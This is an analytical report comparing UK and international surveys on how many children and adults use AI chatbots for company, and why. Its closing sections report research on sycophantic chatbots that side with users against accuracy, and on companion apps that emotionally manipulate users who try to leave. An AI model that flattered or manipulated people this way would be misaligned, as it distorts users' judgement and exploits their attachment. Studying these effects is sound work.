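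Among teenagers, those who role-play outnumber those who gave company as a reason by at least roughly two to one. If the same were true of adults, no more than about 6% of the adult base would have been looking for company. That would put adult users below the children's 9% if the base is users, and about level with it if the base is all adults. But there is no particular reason to think adults follow the same pattern, since fewer of them may play with characters for fun, and those who talk to characters may be more likely to want company.

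The 2025 Ipsos poll, whose adult wording is closest to the children's question, put the adult figure at 11%, two points above the children's 9%. The margin of error on that gap is 1.9 points, so the poll doesn't establish whether the rates differ. Even if the two percentages cover comparable groups, rounding alone could put the gap inside or outside the margin.

The adult survey also left out Northern Ireland, but this matters much less. Even if children there were twice as likely as the UK average to use chatbots for company, excluding them would lower the children's figure only from 9% to about 8.7%.

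Parents' involvement in the children's survey could matter more. If one in four of the children who sought company hid it because a parent was there, the true share would be 12% rather than 9%, and the gap with adult users would disappear on the reading most favourable to children. Adults may also hide it out of embarrassment, but they are more likely to have filled in the survey alone.

### Teenagers and young adults

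Each adult average combines 20-year-olds with 80-year-olds, who use AI very differently, so it can hide a large gap between younger adults and children. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of adults under 35 and 3% of older adults sought company from chatbots. Under-35s are about three in ten adults, so the adult average would be about 8%, almost the same as the children's 7.3%. But the younger adults would be nearly three times as likely as children to seek company from chatbots.

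There are no adult age bands for November, so the best guide is Ofcom's April research, in which 79% of people aged 16 to 24 used AI tools. In the May research on children, the figure for ages 16 and 17 was 66%. Both groups include ages 16 and 17, so if the surveys measured the same thing, about 83% of those aged 18 to 24 must have used AI for the average to reach 79%. Use was apparently still rising with age after 18.

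The 79% figure for young adults dates from autumn 2025 and is within sampling error of the 81% Ofcom found among children a year later. Adult use has very probably grown since then, so the youngest adults may now be level with children or ahead of them. The 17-point gap between children and adults is then likely to come mostly from lower use among older adults, with little difference between 17-year-olds and 20-year-olds.

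Companionship may follow a similar pattern. Among AI users aged 25 to 34, 19% used AI for conversation (with a margin of error of about 2.5 points), compared with 11% of child AI users who had used it as someone to talk to or as a friend. The adult wording is looser, and some of the 19% were surely doing other things, such as practising a language. The wording would explain the whole gap if about two-fifths of those young adults meant something other than company. That is quite possible, so the figures are only modest evidence that young adult AI users are more likely than child users to use it for companionship.

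Age bands from the November survey would be of limited help because they would contain so few young adults. A sample of 2,081 adults probably includes about 220 people aged 18 to 24, of whom perhaps 175 use chatbots. A result of 12% among those users would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. Even with identical questions, Ofcom could detect a difference between teenagers and the youngest adults only if it was about five points or more. To detect a smaller difference, Ofcom would have to combine several rounds of the survey or interview more young adults.

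### Who uses chatbots for company more

Ofcom's published figures do not establish whether children or adults are more likely to use a chatbot for company. The most reasonable guess is that the averages are fairly close, near one in ten users in each group, and that the rate is higher among adults in their twenties and early thirties. The guess about young adults rests mostly on the 19%, and the answers to one well-worded survey question could show that it is wrong.

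In absolute numbers, more adults than children almost certainly use chatbots for company. The UK has roughly eight million children aged 8 to 17, so 7.3% of them is just under 600,000. Great Britain has more than 50 million adults, so a little over 1% of them would match that number. In the April research, about 6.5% of all adults used AI for conversation. Even if only one in five of those adults used it for company, they would still outnumber the children.

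## Why other surveys find much higher shares

Ofcom found that 9% of children who use chatbots do so for company. In the year before, other researchers had reported that a third of UK adults, and four in five young adults, used AI for what sounds like a similar purpose. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. They worded their questions differently, asked about different periods and included different products, and some reported shares of everyone while others reported shares of users. Who answers online surveys also affects the results.

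### A third of UK adults

The AI Security Institute is a UK government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their effects on people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults surveyed had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. The executive summary calls this "over a third", which is slightly too high.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a paper with results from the same survey, describes these purposes as "companionship, social interaction or emotional support". Any one of the three was enough to be counted, so a widow who talks to ChatGPT every evening would count, and so would someone who once asked it how to calm down before a driving test. Ofcom's answer option for children, "company or someone to talk to", roughly covers companionship and social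 interaction but not emotional support.

The institute also asked about a whole year, while Ofcom asked children about six months. A longer period adds few regular users but more people who did something only once or twice, and there seem to be many of these. The institute reports how often people used AI for emotional purposes, which the coverage of Ofcom's survey doesn't. Only 8% of adults did so weekly and 4% daily. The share who did so at least once a week is 12% if the weekly figure excludes daily users, and 8% if it includes them. So about two-thirds to three-quarters of the 33% who used AI this way did so less than once a week.

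The institute also counted a wide range of products. It included voice assistants, so a man who lives alone and chats to his smart speaker could be counted. Among those who had used AI for emotional purposes, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. If the institute had counted only companion products, its figure would have been about 2% (5% of a third).

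The 33% is also a share of all adults, whereas Ofcom's 9% is a share of chatbot users. Ofcom found that 54% of adults used AI tools in autumn 2025. If that were true of the institute's sample, about 61% of its AI users would have turned to AI for emotional purposes, far more than the 12% of AI users in Ofcom's survey who said they used it for conversation. Voice assistants may explain part of the gap, because someone who talks to a smart speaker may not think of it as using AI. The institute's sample may also have contained unusually keen AI users. It matched the census, but the participants were answering questions before an experiment on relationships with AI, and people who dislike chatbots have little reason to sign up for such a study.

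### Four in five young adults

The highest figure comes from the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation. Muldoon and Mullally (2025), in *Me, myself and AI*, surveyed 1,160 people aged 18 to 24 in the UK, and 79% said they had used an AI companion. (Internet Matters gave its own report on children almost the same title.)

Muldoon and Mullally define AI companions as "digital personas designed to simulate meaningful social relationships", and contrast them with chatbots that answer questions or complete tasks. Replika fits that definition and ChatGPT normally doesn't. But the published question was only "Have you ever used an AI companion?", so people had to decide what counted as one, and many probably had ChatGPT in mind.

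The respondents' other answers suggest that they were thinking of chatbots like ChatGPT more than companion apps like Replika. Asked why they used AI companions, 66% chose curiosity about the technology and 50% chose life advice, but only 10% chose friendship. Asked for the most beneficial thing about companions, a third chose learning new and interesting things, another third chose helpful advice, and 3% chose feeling less alone.

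Ofcom's adult survey from the same autumn supports the same conclusion. It found that 79% of people aged 16 to 24 used AI tools of any kind. The Autonomy Institute's figure for companion products is also 79%, probably by coincidence, but if that figure were right, nearly every young AI user would have tried a companion product.

People also call general-purpose assistants companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed data from 467 British and American adults who use AI socially. About 75% of them named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their AI companion, and about 20% named a dedicated companion app.

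The 79% also includes anyone who had ever used a companion. A fifth of the young adults had used one only once or twice, and 41% used one at least a few times a week. The answers about time are less reliable. Only 15% said they interacted with a companion daily, yet 55% chose 30 minutes or more when asked how long they did so each day. Muldoon and Mullally cite the 55% as a sign of lasting appeal. It seems more likely that people who chat for five minutes now and then chose "30 minutes" because it was the lowest option above "not at all".

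Muldoon and Mullally's narrower questions gave results much closer to other research. When they asked whether people had ever sought emotional advice or therapeutic support from an AI companion, 40% said yes. In the AI Security Institute's data, 33% of all adults used AI for emotional purposes, and the odds of doing so fell by about 2% with each year of age. A crude calculation from those figures gives roughly 45% for a 21-year-old, which suggests that the two surveys roughly agree when they ask about similar things.

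The share who chose friendship, 10%, is even closer to Ofcom's 9%. Almost everyone in the sample answered that question, apparently including people who had never used a companion. If only users chose friendship, about 13% of them gave it as a reason.

### Different questions for the same people

When two surveys find different shares, we can't be certain whether the difference comes from the questions or from the people who answered them. If one survey asks the same people several questions, any difference between the results must come from the questions.

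For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. They first explained what an AI chatbot was, with examples, and asked whether people had used one. They then asked those who had whether any chatbot they had used was an AI companion. Of the whole sample, 20% had used an AI companion. The Autonomy Institute's figure was much higher, at 79%, but its survey covered only young adults.

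Age is unlikely to explain such a large difference. People aged 18 to 24 are about a tenth of UK adults. If 79% of them had used a companion, the average among older adults would have to be only about 14% to give 20% overall, which would require a very sharp drop in use at some age after 24. A better explanation is that Enock and Margetts had already let people report using ChatGPT, so fewer of them counted it again as a companion.

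Even their 20% may be too high for companion products alone, since the AI Security Institute's figures imply that fewer than 2% of adults had used one for emotional purposes in the past year. Some of the 20% may have tried a character app once for fun, and others may have counted a general chatbot with a personality setting as a companion.

Enock and Margetts also asked how often people used chatbots for particular purposes. The table shows three ways of adding up the answers from those who use chatbots at least weekly.

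| Use among weekly chatbot users | Very often | At least occasionally | At all, even very rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and emotional support | 12% | 31% | 55% |
| Deep and meaningful conversation | 8% | 25% | 48% |
| Role-play and character-based interaction | 5% | 14% | 31% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that either 12% or 55% of regular users turn to chatbots for emotional support. Both figures come from the same people's answers to the same question. Enock and Margetts used the middle column in their summary.

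The last column also makes the AI Security Institute's 33% less surprising. About 68% of Enock and Margetts's sample were weekly users, and 55% of those users had used a chatbot for support, however rarely. That is about 37% of everyone surveyed. A survey of this kind that counts even very rare use should find that about a third of adults have done so.

### What Australian children reported

eSafety, the Australian regulator, put a similarly wide range of questions to 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. It gave them a list of products and asked which they had used, and its researchers then sorted the products into assistants and companions according to how companies marketed them. The children didn't have to know what an AI companion was. eSafety left out home assistants such as Alexa and Siri.

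On this measure, 78% of the children had used an assistant at some point and 8% had used a companion. Over the previous four weeks, the figures were 65% and 4%. The shorter period halved the companion figure but reduced the assistant figure by only a sixth, probably because many children try a companion app and then stop.

Counting users of companion products is still a poor way to estimate how many people use chatbots for companionship. In eSafety's survey, half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for a personal or social purpose, such as getting advice about their health or chatting about their interests. Of those who had used a companion, 45% had used it for such a purpose. eSafety suggests that some children were reluctant to admit what they did with companion apps, or that its questions missed some uses.

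eSafety also asked why children had ever used assistants or companions, and this is the nearest match to what Ofcom asked. Of those who had used either, 5% said they "wanted company or to feel less lonely", and 6% said they needed someone to talk to. Ofcom combined these two ideas in one answer. Depending on how many Australian children chose both, between 6% and 11% chose at least one, and Ofcom's 9% falls within that range.

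Broader questions to the same children produced much larger figures. 29% gave at least one of nine personal or social reasons, such as wanting to ask about something private or embarrassing, or wanting to practise chatting. When eSafety asked what they had done, 54% reported at least one personal or social use. These uses included asking for advice about physical health, which a third of users had done, so a boy who asked ChatGPT about a sore knee would count towards the 54%.

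eSafety recruited children through a parent, so, like Ofcom, it had to consider whether they would hide things from their parents. It warns that some may have under-reported their use of companions. But only 43% of parents whose child reported using a companion knew about it, so many children were evidently willing to report use that their parents didn't know about.

### When a chatbot seems like a friend

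Questions about how users see a chatbot tend to produce higher shares than questions about why they use it. In a February 2026 poll by the phone company Vodafone, 31% of chatbot users aged 11 to 16 said the chatbot was like a friend. Internet Matters had earlier found 35% with a similar question.

A child can say this without having gone to the chatbot for friendship. Chatbots are polite and patient, so a girl who uses one only for help with chemistry may well find it friendly. In eSafety's survey, 17% of users had hung out with an AI or chatted about their interests, which the questionnaire described as "a bit like a friend", but only 5% said they had used one because they wanted a friend.

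*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared people's main reason for using chatbots with how they described their relationship with the chatbot and, for those who donated them, with their chat histories. When people had to choose one main reason, 11.8% chose companionship. Of the rest, 46.8% still used terms related to companionship when describing the relationship. Counting both groups raises the share from about 12% to 53%. Among people who chose another main reason and donated their chat histories, 47.8% had at least one companion-like conversation.

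The respondents were all chatbot users, so the percentages don't apply to the public. But they show that asking people why they use chatbots can miss many who came for something else and ended up chatting. Ofcom's question probably misses fewer, because children could tick several reasons and company didn't have to be the main one. The broader measures can count too many people, since a single friendly conversation may mean very little to the person who had it.

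### Who answers online surveys

Muldoon and Mullally, like Enock and Margetts, recruited people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with people who take part in online studies. Its users seem to be much more familiar with AI than the general public. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 93% had used a chatbot, 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good.

Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of the public had used one of these systems and 35% used one at least weekly. Their own weekly figure is 68%, nearly twice as high, even though they surveyed people in December 2025 and use has been growing. They matched their sample to the population by age, gender and region, but this evidently didn't correct for enthusiasm about technology.

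This affects shares of all respondents more than shares of users. If weekly users are twice as common on Prolific as in the country, the share of the whole sample that uses chatbots for support could be about twice the true figure. The share of weekly users who do so may be roughly right, unless those on Prolific also use chatbots differently. The bias is probably smaller in the Autonomy Institute's survey, because most young adults use AI anyway.

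### Counting visits

Website traffic data records what devices did, so it does not depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. But it counts visits, which makes it hard to work out how many people visited or what they wanted.

Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) gives 1.8 billion UK visits to ChatGPT in the first eight months of 2025, up from 368 million in the same period of 2024. The 2025 total averages about 225 million visits a month, which could be 7.5 million people visiting once a day or 30 million visiting once or twice a week. The total also doesn't distinguish visits for help with a spreadsheet from visits to talk about a divorce.

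Traffic to companion platforms gives a better idea of purpose, but it measures visits rather than people. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* found that people return to romantic and sexual sites less often than to companion sites that mix romance with coaching and other support. The romantic and sexual sites' share of users may therefore be larger than their 44% share of UK visits.

Estimates of monthly users are closer to a count of people. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reported that a companion service run by Novi had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025. Even 300,000 is less than 0.5% of the UK population. Adding up the users of many such services can count the same person several times, as Muldoon and Mullally acknowledge about their estimate of 68 million monthly users of English-language companion apps worldwide.

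None of this covers general-purpose assistants, where most chatbot companionship seems to happen. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* recommends asking the companies behind these assistants what share of their use is parasocial. The companies have records of the conversations, so they could produce a figure that depends much less on people's memories, although someone would still have to decide which conversations count as parasocial.

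### Which figures compare with Ofcom's 9%

The table lists the questions from narrowest to broadest. The order is partly a matter of judgement, because a question can cover few products but many purposes.

| Study | Whom the share describes | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | Australian users aged 10–17 | Wanting company or to feel less lonely, as a reason, ever | 5% |
| Ofcom's November survey | UK chatbot users aged 8–17 | Company or someone to talk to, as a reason, in six months | 9% |
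| Muldoon and Mullally | UK adults aged 18–24 | Friendship, as a reason | 10% |
| Enock and Margetts | All UK adults | Any use of an AI companion, ever | 20% |
| eSafety | Australian users aged 10–17 | Any of nine personal or social reasons, ever | 29% |
| Vodafone | Chatbot users aged 11–16 | Calling the chatbot like a friend | 31% |
| AI Security Institute | All UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, in a year | 33% |
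| eSafety | Australian users aged 10–17 | Any personal or social use, including health advice, ever | 54% |
| Muldoon and Mullally | UK adults aged 18–24 | Anything they considered an AI companion, ever | 79% |

The fairest comparison for Ofcom's 9% is the 6% to 11% of Australian users who told eSafety they wanted company or someone to talk to. eSafety asked about any time in the past, which should raise its figure, but it described needing someone to talk to as having nobody else to talk to, which should lower it.

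Ofcom's own 11% figure from May is also a reasonable comparison if it is a share of AI users, as PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports. The 10% figure for friendship is a looser match because it covers only young adults, recruited through Prolific.

The 33% and 79% figures cannot fairly be compared with Ofcom's, and neither is a reason to think Ofcom's figure is wrong. If British children resemble Australian ones, Ofcom could have found that more than half of the child users in its survey had used AI for personal or social purposes just by asking the broader question.

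## Who turns to chatbots for company, and why

Children who tick "company or someone to talk to" tell Ofcom what they used the chatbot for, but not why they wanted company or chose a chatbot for it. They might have no friends, want to talk while their friends are asleep, or be bored on a long coach journey. Other researchers have asked more directly about motives and circumstances. In their studies, some users seem isolated, but most young people who use chatbots for company also have a close friend they see in person.

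### Children with no one else to talk to

Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025, and 64% had used a chatbot. Of those users, 12% agreed that they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to, 15% would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person, and 35% said talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend.

All three shares were higher among vulnerable children. Internet Matters counts children as vulnerable if they have an education, health and care plan (in England, a legal document setting out the support a child with special needs must get), receive special educational needs support, or have a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help.

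| Statement | Vulnerable users who agreed | Other users who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot makes me feel happy | 53% | 33% |
| Talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend | 50% | 31% |
| I would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person | 26% | 12% |
| I use chatbots because I don't have anyone else to speak to | 23% | 9% |

Only about 133 of the users were vulnerable, so the 23% figure has a margin of error of about seven points. The 14-point gap in the last row is still too large to be explained by chance.

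But there were nearly four times as many other users, so the percentages work out at about 31 vulnerable children and 45 others who said they had no one else to speak to. A school that looked only at its special needs register would miss more than half of these children. The definition of "vulnerable" also puts a child with diabetes in the same group as one with severe anxiety, and leaves out a healthy child who has just moved to a new town and knows nobody.

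Some of the children who agreed with the statement "I don't have anyone else to speak to" may have meant only that nobody was around at the time. One 14-year-old boy in the focus groups liked being able to socialise with a chatbot when "everyone's offline or everyone's out". He evidently has people to talk to, but he could still have agreed with the statement. When Internet Matters asked children to pick their reasons for chatting, only 6% of users said they wanted a friend and 3% wanted emotional help or therapy. Wanting a friend was again more common among vulnerable users, at 16% against 4%.

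These answers are about a year and a half old. Vodafone's more recent poll found that a similar share saw the chatbot as like a friend, but that doesn't confirm how many have nobody else.

### Age and sex among adults

Enock and Margetts tested how age, sex, education and political views related to each kind of chatbot use among adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. They tested each trait while holding the other three constant.

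Age was the most consistent factor in who used chatbots for personal and emotional support. The odds of doing so (the share of people who do divided by the share who don't) were 26% lower with each extra ten years of age. If 31% of weekly users in their mid-forties seek this support, that implies roughly 45% of weekly users aged 25 and 20% of those aged 65 do.

Men's odds of seeking support were about a third lower than women's, which would be consistent with roughly 27% of men and 35% of women doing so. Men's odds of role-playing were about 50% higher, consistent with roughly 17% of men and 12% of women. The adults Ofcom counts as talking with AI characters may therefore be a rather more male group than those who go to a chatbot for comfort.

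The pattern for role-play looks similar among American teenagers. In a survey by the Digital Wellness Lab (2026), a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, 40% of boys frequently role-played with chatbots, compared with 23% of girls. Boys were also more likely to see a chatbot as a potential friend, at 46% against 33%. Daily use differed by almost the same ratio, at 42% of boys and 30% of girls, so boys may be more likely to see chatbots as potential friends because they use them more.

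A university degree made no clear difference to whether adults used chatbots for companionship, meaning support, deep conversation or role-play, but graduates had 86% higher odds than other adults of using them for practical tasks.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), the press release for this research, describes a rise that the survey couldn't measure. Enock and Margetts surveyed people only once, in December 2025, and call their results a baseline for future comparisons. The survey does offer some indirect evidence of growth, since 17% of weekly users had started using chatbots within the previous six months. If any of these newcomers wanted support, the number of people seeking it probably rose, but the share of users seeking it could still have fallen if most newcomers used chatbots for other things.

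### Most young companion users have friends

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab published a much larger study on 17 November 2026, a week before Ofcom's release. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) put the sample at more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A Russian article by the cybersecurity news site SecurityLab (2026), *The algorithm will listen but won't save you* (rough translation), gave the exact number as 15,925. Gallup surveyed them online between 28 May and 21 August.

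Among them, 33% had used AI as a companion, 82% had used it to look things up and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had a close friend they saw in person.

Most young people who use AI as a companion must also have a close friend they see. Even if all of the 7% without such a friend were among the 33% who use AI this way, nearly four-fifths of companion users (26 of the 33 percentage points) would still have one.

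Having a close friend doesn't guarantee feeling close to anyone, though. Gault describes the 93% as having a strong in-person friendship, but the Russian newspaper Vek (2026) reports that only 41% rated their in-person friendship highly for support and closeness (the article's title means roughly *Real friendship matters more to young people than online contact*).

The study included the UK, but the coverage gives no British figure for companionship. That figure is probably below 33%. Young people in the UK, the US and Canada showed the least interest in AI. Only 20% used it at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. Nearly half of those in the three English-speaking countries had used AI only a few times in the past month or not at all.

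Opinions of AI companions varied widely by country. Almost half of Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Loneliness alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Australians and Poles may use different products or expect different things from a chatbot companion.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. Gallup's researchers acknowledge that this difference doesn't show whether loneliness leads people to AI or AI affects their social lives.

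Suppose a survey of 1,000 young people finds that 330 use a chatbot for company and 670 don't. Of the users, 99 (30%) are lonely, compared with 134 (20%) of the non-users. At least three sequences of events could have led to that result, even if nothing changed for the non-users.

| What happened before the survey | Lonely before they started using a chatbot, out of 330 | Lonely at the time of the survey, out of 330 |
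|---|---|---|
| Lonely people were more likely to start, and it made no difference to them | 99 | 99 |
| Lonely people were no more likely to start, and it made some users lonely | 66 | 99 |
| Lonely people were much more likely to start, and it helped some of them | 132 | 99 |

The survey records only the last column. Chatbots had no effect on loneliness in the first case, increased it in the second and reduced it in the third, but users end up lonelier than everyone else in all three. A link between loneliness and chatbot use could therefore appear even if chatbots relieve loneliness.

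Lacking a trusted adult outside the family could also make young people both lonely and more likely to ask a chatbot for advice that others would get from an aunt or a football coach. Gallup found that young people without such an adult were much more likely to have no close friends of any kind, even after allowing for their country, age, sex and relationship with their parents. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for company, which may just mean that some people are more comfortable typing.

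The wording of the question may add to the link between loneliness and companion use. If two students had the same conversation with ChatGPT on a Friday night, the one with no plans for Saturday might call it companionship, while the other might call it messing about. The lonelier student would then be more likely to be counted as a companion user.

The next stage of Gallup's project, due in early 2027, may not settle the matter, because Vek describes it as a closer look at young people's experiences, which may not involve questioning the same people again.

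There is less evidence about older adults. Enock and Margetts did not ask about loneliness, and Gallup's sample included no one over 22. The home worker in Ofcom's interviews felt less isolated while typing to an AI, but that is one person's experience.

### Constant availability

The boy in the focus group was drawn to chatbots mainly because they answer even at two in the morning, whereas a friend might be out with other people. Some companies also put chatbots in the apps where children already talk to each other. Snapchat's My AI, which 31% of the children surveyed by Internet Matters had used, appears in the app like a friend and, for many users, sits at the top of their chat list.

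Convenience may matter more than trust for adults. Enock and Margetts found that 90% of people at least somewhat trusted friends and family for information about personal relationships, but only 38% trusted chatbots. Many people evidently consult a chatbot about their problems without thinking it is the best source of advice. The researchers suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits their figures.

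Availability helps explain when people seek company from a chatbot, but not who does, because the chatbot is equally available to everyone who has the app. It also means that people are often choosing between the chatbot and something else on their phone, which for a lonely teenager may be TikTok. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found seeing people in person.

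### Freedom from judgement

People may also tell a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to tell a friend. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* quotes a teenager in a study by Hopelab, an American youth mental health organisation, as saying that "real people are mean and judging and AI isn't". The teenager also mentioned being lonely, so the two motives can go together.

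KEYT's *Young people turn to AI to be 'their real, unfiltered selves'* gives an example of what young people may be avoiding. A high school student told Alison Lee, a researcher at the human connection nonprofit The Rithm Project, that nobody dances at prom any more. The student blamed Instagram, because anyone who looked silly could end up on a classmate's feed. Talking to a chatbot doesn't carry the same risk of embarrassment in front of classmates.

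Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, and more than a third said they had an AI companion. Most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). The word "some" makes this fairly easy to agree with, since almost everyone has a relative they wouldn't confide in.

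A better test is whether people choose a chatbot over a person for serious conversations. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media, surveyed 1,060 US teenagers in spring 2025. About a third of those who used AI companions had discussed something important or serious with one instead of with a person, half of them only once or twice, according to FOX 13's *31% of teens find AI chats "as satisfying or more satisfying"*. Two-thirds found AI conversations less satisfying than those with friends, so most of them probably used the chatbot for the occasional awkward subject.

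A 17-year-old girl in the Internet Matters focus groups asked ChatGPT about some situations because she didn't want to "bug somebody else". Her worry about being a nuisance differs slightly from fear of what a friend would think.

Evidence about British adults is mostly indirect. Women were more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support. If men find it harder to open up to other people, this counts slightly against the idea that people turn to chatbots because they can't open up to anyone else. But Enock and Margetts didn't ask adults whether embarrassment played a part, and women may seek more support of every kind.

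### Curiosity and boredom

Many more children say they chat out of curiosity or for fun than because they want a friend. In the Internet Matters survey, 40% of users chatted out of curiosity, 24% chatted for fun or escapism, 18% were "just chatting" and 6% wanted a friend. A 14-year-old boy said the characters on Character.AI, a role-play service, gave him "something to do at the end of the day". Curiosity was also the most common reason among the young adults Muldoon and Mullally surveyed.

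Curiosity explains why people try an AI companion better than it explains why they keep using one. Among the adults in Enock and Margetts's survey who had ever used an AI companion, 31% had done so only once or twice, and they may well have been curious and then lost interest. But 44% used one at least weekly, and the novelty of that presumably wears off after a few months.

Boredom can last much longer, and it is harder to tell apart from loneliness. A teenager may have nothing to do on a Tuesday evening because nobody has invited them anywhere. When asked for a reason, most teenagers would probably find it easier to say they were bored than lonely.

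### Practice for real conversations

Some people use a chatbot to get better at talking to other people. Children told Internet Matters that they used chatbots to practise conversations they wanted to have with friends. A 14-year-old girl used one when she didn't know how to word a message, and a 14-year-old boy thought it could help him find something kind to say to a friend.

Surveys often count practising conversation with a chatbot as companionship. According to the American parenting site HomeWord, Common Sense Media found that 33% of teenagers used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that included conversation practice, friendship and romance. A boy who rehearses asking someone to the cinema is hoping to spend time with that person instead of the chatbot. The survey would count him the same way whether or not he asks, although the rehearsal may have become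 a substitute if he never does.

Adults also use chatbots to prepare for conversations with other people. One participant in Ofcom's interviews asked ChatGPT how to answer an ex-boyfriend. Enock and Margetts count talking through relationship problems as personal and emotional support, so some of the 31% who seek such support may have been preparing to talk to a partner.

### From practical tasks to personal talk

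Some people may start using a chatbot for homework or work emails and gradually come to use it for company without deciding to, as in the first part of Carrigan's pipeline.

The figures fit the idea that people may start using chatbots for practical help and later turn to them for support. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 91% of weekly users used chatbots for practical tasks at least occasionally and 31% used them for support. At least 22% therefore did both, or about seven in ten of those who sought support. In the Internet Matters survey, children's most common reason for using chatbots was schoolwork, at 42%, so many of those who later confide in a chatbot could have started using it for that.

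But these figures don't show whether people first used chatbots for company or for practical help. Someone could have turned to ChatGPT after a divorce and only later discovered that it was good at tax questions. The type of product doesn't determine the order either. One 15-year-old girl in the focus groups used Replika, a companion app, to help her redecorate her room and decide how to wear her hair to school.

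Enock and Margetts's data could provide a first test of whether people drift from practical tasks to personal talk. They asked people how long they had been using chatbots, but didn't include this when they analysed who sought support. If people do drift, those who have used chatbots for more than a year should be more likely to seek support than newcomers of the same age and sex. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check. Finding this difference would not prove that people drift, because those who took up chatbots early may always have been more inclined to confide in them. If there were no difference, drift would look much less likely to be common.

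## What companionship use does to people, and what Ofcom can regulate

The best evidence on how chatbots affect people comes from experiments, because surveys can't show whether chatbots make people lonely. The experiments suggest that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, but that people can grow more attached to one over several weeks without feeling any better overall. The main trials tested adults, but even if the results were the same for children, Ofcom could do little about attachment itself, because the Online Safety Act deals mainly with illegal and harmful content.

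### The concerns in *Artificial Intimacy*

Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* raises the concern that chatbots agree with people too readily, according to Children of the Digital Age's *What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (2026). Ofcom also highlights research, described in Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026), on companion apps that put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) has similar worries about constant responsiveness, long-term memory and prompts that invite intimacy, but points out that these features also make a companion feel supportive.

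The features can work together. Suppose a teenager complains to a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. The chatbot takes her side, brings up the quarrel the next day, and sounds hurt when she leaves for dinner.

In survey results from Ofcom's paper, half of the British adults who had interacted with an AI character felt emotionally connected to it, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026). If these are the 12% who had talked with AI characters, only about 80 to 125 people in the survey felt connected, and the margin of error on "half" would be six to eight percentage points.

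Among children who use chatbots, 69% felt supported by the one they used, while 9% used one for company. So at least 60% felt supported without giving company as a reason. Many of them may have felt supported because the chatbot helped with schoolwork. Children of the Digital Age rightly warns that feeling supported is different from receiving effective emotional care, and that the figure doesn't show whether a child's wellbeing improved.

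The same article puts the role-play figure, which the press reported as "just over a third", at 35% of recent chatbot users aged 13 to 17. This covers role-play at any time in the past, so it includes a teenager who tried it once, two years ago.

### Chatbots that agree too much

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. According to Children of the Digital Age, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models for a March 2026 paper in *Science* and found that the models supported users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is a relative difference, so if people took the user's side in 40 cases out of 100, the models would take it in about 60.

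The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. People who talked to an excessively agreeable AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to take steps to settle a disagreement with someone else. They also tended to trust and prefer the AI that agreed with them. This gives companies an incentive to make chatbots agreeable, and a company that tunes its chatbot to please users may end up rewarding it for agreeing.

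These experiments measured what people thought and intended. They don't show whether anyone lost a friend as a result. Some participants may also have been right about their quarrel.

Making a chatbot warmer can have a similar effect. In *Nature* in April, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to respond more warmly. The warmer versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with incorrect beliefs, and their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher across the tasks. Much of the appeal of companion apps comes from their warmth, so their developers may have to work harder than others to keep the answers accurate.

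A later set of five studies, with 3,075 participants in all, looked at repeated use, which is closer to companionship. During a three-week experiment with an agreeable AI, participants became less satisfied with their interactions with other people and more inclined to ask the AI for advice. By the end they were almost as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. Part of the change may be habit formed over three weeks of regular use, though habit doesn't explain the lower satisfaction with other people as easily.

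### Chatbots that make it hard to leave

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School did the research on goodbyes that Ofcom highlights. They told companion apps that they were leaving and recorded the replies. Across five apps, an average of 37.4% of replies contained at least one form of emotional manipulation, according to Children of the Digital Age.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. A sixth app, a wellness chatbot called Flourish, produced none, so a company can evidently build a chatbot that lets people leave without manipulating them. The tests date from 2025, so some of the apps may behave differently now.

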